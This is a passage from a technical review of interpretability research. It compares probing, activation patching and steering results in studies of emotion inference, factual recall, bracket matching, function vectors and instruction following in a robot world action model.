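Gains are also hard to compare across layers or datasets, because the room for improvement varies. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input doesn't state. The probes predicted the total weight of the evidence, with the studies' reported sampling errors as the baseline. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, as if the representation had become worse. But the most that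 a linear probe with access to the whole input could gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The share

$$\frac{R^2_{O,H} - R^2_O}{R^2_I - R^2_O}$$

stayed at 0.95, where *O* is the baseline, *H* the model's activations and *I* the full input.

The same problem arises when comparing layers within one model. If a probe on the residual stream entering layer 25 already reaches 97% accuracy, that layer's MLP can add at most 3 points, so a small gain there doesn't mean the MLP does less than an early one. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain would make the layers easier to compare, but the ratio becomes very noisy when the largest possible gain is small.

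### Emotion at three sites in ten models

Conditional probing still doesn't test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and the head knockouts on secure code showed no clear link between a head's probe accuracy and the effect of knocking it out on the model's behaviour. Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher copies an activation from a run on a source input into a run on a target input with a different answer. If the output switches to the source's answer, the activation carried enough of the difference between the two inputs to determine the output.

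Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, probed and patched the same three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. The texts were short accounts of personal events, each labelled by its writer with one of 13 emotions. For example, one writer chose pride for an account of baking a strawberry cobbler. The prompt gave two solved examples, and the model had to name the emotion as its next token.

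The probes read the last token of the prompt. Accuracy on the residual stream rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it peaked by layer 10. Accuracy on MLP outputs closely followed accuracy on the stream. Accuracy on attention outputs also rose with depth but was more scattered. Probe accuracy alone would give little reason to single out any sublayer.

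Patching separated the sites much more clearly. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the residual stream had no effect in early layers and usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onwards. Replacement in late layers is bound to succeed, because the stream at the last token eventually contains everything the model uses to pick the next token. Replacing attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and replacing MLP outputs worked only in slightly later middle layers. The other nine models showed the same pattern, at depths that varied by model.

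Several other tests in Llama 3.2 1B are consistent with this. Setting a single layer's attention output to zero lowered accuracy most clearly at layer 10. In later layers it made little difference, even when the researchers removed the attention outputs at all token positions. Layer 9 was the first in which the last token attended mainly to emotionally important words. Adding a probe's direction for an emotion to the residual stream also became much more effective after layer 9. In a control task, where the model had to name the first word of the text instead, patching was most effective in the final layers.

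Tak and colleagues conclude that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from the text and that the MLPs just after it process the result. There is good evidence that these layers write the information at the last token and that the model uses it, but this evidence doesn't show where the model first computes the emotion. The layer-10 heads may combine scattered cues, or they may copy a result that earlier layers computed at some word in the story. The researchers patched the last few tokens of the prompt and of the story and found a localised effect only at the final token, but this test could miss a result spread over many words.

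The choice of texts also affects what the probes measured. Tak and colleagues kept only the texts on which the model's answer matched the writer's label, at least 2,700 per model. The models' answers matched on roughly 40% of texts or somewhat more, and human readers' answers on about half. Because the label is always the model's own answer in the remaining texts, a perfect linear probe must exist at the last layer. The model's score for each emotion is itself a weighted sum of the final stream, and its answer is the emotion with the highest score. (The normalisation divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change which is highest.) The results therefore show when the model's answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the emotion does. Testing the probes on texts where the model's answer differed from the writer's label could separate the two.

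Each patch covered several neighbouring layers, so the results show only roughly where the information is computed. The main experiments used windows of five layers, and some of the detailed ones used three. If only layer 10 mattered, three-layer windows centred on layers 9, 10 and 11 would all succeed, and that is the range the researchers report. Single-layer patches also worked best at layer 10, but wider windows worked better, so other layers must contribute. Larger models needed wider windows.

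### A follow-up in which only the stream transferred the answer

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tried to extend these results to more datasets in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, with a different outcome. They probed five Llama and Gemma models for six emotions, using the same personal accounts as well as tweets, dialogues and machine-written scenarios. On the personal accounts, with solved examples in the prompt, the best probe on an attention output in Llama-3.1-8B reached 83% and the best probe on the residual stream reached 82%. But patching attention or MLP outputs rarely transferred the emotion, even across five-layer windows, while patching the stream worked well.

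This conflicts with the earlier result, because Tak and colleagues tested the same model with a similar prompt. They used only texts that the model answered correctly, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the model's errors would also have made patching the stream less successful. The two studies also differed in the number of emotions and the details of their prompts.

The two results may be closer than they look, because the measure is only whether patching switches the answer. Suppose ten layers each add one unit of evidence for the right emotion. Patching five of them leaves the target's emotion and the source's tied at five units each. The answer would switch if those five layers instead supplied six of the ten units, but not if they supplied four. Patching the stream after all ten layers replaces all ten units. A modest difference in how evenly a model spreads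 the evidence across layers could therefore turn frequent success into frequent failure. Measuring the change in the two emotions' scores would show partial effects that a count of switched answers misses.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that the layer where emotion is most readable depends partly on the prompt. On tweets in Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy on the residual stream peaked at 57% in layers 3 to 7 when the prompt had no instruction. With a short instruction to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising to 81% in layers 25 to 27. At the last layer, accuracy was 79% with the short instruction but only 56% with a longer one asking for the same thing, close to the 54% without an instruction. Maheswaran and Desarkar use this to explain why Di Palma and colleagues (2025) found emotions in early layers and Tak and colleagues found them in middle layers. When a model doesn't have to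 name an emotion next, there is little need for the emotion to stay readable at the last token.

### Factual recall

Research on how language models recall facts has gone furthest in separating where information is present from where it is computed. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a probe on the residual stream at "of" may find "Rome" in all the late layers. This doesn't show whether the model retrieved it at "of", at "Colosseum", or in several steps.

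Popovič and Färber summarise the standard account, which goes back to Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). Information about the subject builds up at the subject's last token and is present there in the middle to late layers. In the earlier layers, attention brings information about the relation ("is in the city of") to the position just before the answer. Attention at that position then retrieves the answer from what MLPs have written at earlier positions.

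On this account, a head at "of" whose output contains "Rome" moves the fact there, but MLPs at other positions did much of the retrieval. A researcher who probed only the last position could find the head but would miss those MLPs. Splitting the head's output by source token would show that "Rome" came from the subject, but finding which layers put it there would require probes and patches at the subject's position.

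Later work revised this picture. Popovič and Färber cite Chughtai and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) for the finding that several mechanisms contribute to recall, at the subject, the relation and the last position, and that their contributions add up. In that case there may be no single place where the model computes the answer. The following scores are invented, but they show how this can happen:

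| Contribution to the last position | Rome | gladiators | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation, "is in the city of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither the subject's contribution nor the relation's is enough to pick out "Rome", but their sum is. The outcome of patching therefore depends on the source prompt. If the source is about the Brandenburg Gate, replacing the subject's contribution changes the answer to "Berlin", while replacing the relation's contribution does nothing, because the answer to both prompts is a city. If the source is instead about what the Colosseum was famous for, replacing the relation's contribution changes the answer to "gladiators", and the subject's contribution seems not to matter. Each experiment correctly finds the part that differs between its two prompts, but not everything the answer depends on.

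The results from relation probes on attention-head outputs are consistent with this, since most of the information they used came from outside the first entity. But the experiments tested only whether a probe could read the relation, so they can't show which of those heads the model relies on.

### Readable but removable directions in bracket matching

Nested brackets allow a cleaner test because one can calculate every relevant quantity exactly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied models with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models learned to continue balanced strings such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket nested 10 or more deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

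Linear probes on the residual stream could estimate how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were. On the harder versions of the task, the depth estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. But removing the probe's depth directions from the stream did not lower accuracy on those versions, and removing a few distance directions had almost no effect. Removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage, so the method was strong enough to disrupt the model.

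The second layer's attention mattered far more. Its head placed about 98% or more of each closing bracket's attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. Patching results were also consistent with this, since replacing activations before the second layer's attention restored none of a corrupted run's accuracy, while replacing them just afterward restored all of it.

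The head probably writes the type of the opening bracket, which that bracket's embedding already contains. The newly computed information is which bracket matches, and the attention weights encode it. A probe on the head's output could read the bracket type perfectly without showing that the hard part of the task was choosing where to attend.

Sharma and colleagues intervened on queries and keys and found that the depth and distance directions help set the second layer's attention, even though removing these directions had seemed harmless. The timing of the removal may explain this. The probes read the stream at layer 2, apparently after the last attention step. If the researchers removed the directions at the same point, the model had already used them, and the intervention could test only for later use.

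The same pattern appeared in a small test with English-like sentences, where the model had to match a verb to its subject. Probes decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, and blocking the connection from the verb to the subject reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth run presumably found another solution, so models with identical architectures trained on the same task can do the computation in different places.

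### Steering without a readable answer

The opposite case, where an intervention works although a decoder finds nothing, is harder to establish. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving the antonym of a word. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with solved examples, then added it to the residual stream. The study covered 12 tasks in each of six models, or 72 combinations.

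To test readability, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to the residual stream at an earlier layer. It needs no training, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense. A combination counted as readable if the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases at the best layer. It counted as steerable if steering produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases. Ten combinations were steerable but not readable, and three were readable but not steerable.

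This is partly because the decoder was limited. A trained nonlinear probe, checked with control labels, could decode the answer in five of the ten combinations, but none of the decoders Nadaf tried succeeded in the other five.

The comparison also involves two properties. The lens tests whether the *answer*, such as "cold", is readable in a run without steering, whereas the function vector seems to specify which *task* the model should perform. Nadaf reaches a similar view, because the vectors decoded into incoherent lists of words even when they steered with more than 90% accuracy. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. A task instruction in an early layer can lead to an answer that doesn't exist until much later. A direct test of whether the model uses information that can't be read out would probe for the task at the layer where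 the vector works, and the probe might well find it.

The scoring also differs. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated words, but the lens was scored on only one token. An answer that began with another word could therefore count as a success for steering but a failure for the lens. The ten cases are good evidence that intervening can work at a site where the logit lens fails, but much weaker evidence that the model uses information no probe could read.

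### A weak instruction signal at nine sites

"Present but unused" can also be the wrong description when a robot ignores its instructions. World action models, which control a robot by jointly predicting future video and actions, often repeat a familiar movement from training regardless of the instruction. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed one such model, OpenWAM, for the identity of the visible object named in the instruction. They read nine sites in each of its 30 blocks: the queries, keys, values and output of self-attention, the output of cross-attention to the text, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream after each of the three sublayers.

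In the original model, probe accuracy averaged 51.5% across all 270 combinations of block and site, while a probe that ignored the instruction would score exactly 50%. After further training on scenes that paired the same picture with different instructions and movements, the average was 77.5%. Accuracy rose significantly at 257 of the 270 combinations, so the improvement alone doesn't show which component is responsible.

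The faint signal in the original model could nevertheless control behaviour. Let $\Delta_A$ be object A's activation minus object B's when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ the same difference when it names B. The researchers split these into a part *I* that flips with the instruction and a part *U* that stays the same:

$$I = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}, \qquad U = \frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{2}$$

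*U* includes the difference in the objects' appearance and the model's usual bias towards one of them. Amplifying *I* raised the success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting *U* towards the instructed object raised it to 50.8%.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the instruction influences the model but a stronger habit overrides it. The sizes of the two parts support this. At block 8, the average *I* had a length of 3.4 and the average *U* 26.1. A linear probe that has to be right under both instructions needs $w \cdot I > |w \cdot U|$, which is difficult when *U* is so much larger and varies between scenes. That may be why accuracy was so close to chance.

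However, the researchers multiplied *I* by 32, which at block 8 would make it about four times as long as *U*. The result shows that the direction can control the model, but not that it has much influence at its normal strength. A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained the model so that a linear readout could identify the instructed object, then discarded the readout. Success on the full benchmark rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. *I* grew to a length of 14.1 and kept nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.90), so the training seems mostly to have strengthened an existing signal.

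In these models, text reaches the picture tokens only through cross-attention, so any information they carry about the instruction must have entered through a cross-attention output. Self-attention can then spread that information to other parts of the picture. Conditional probing of each cross-attention output, with the residual stream just before it as the baseline, could narrow down the blocks where the information enters.
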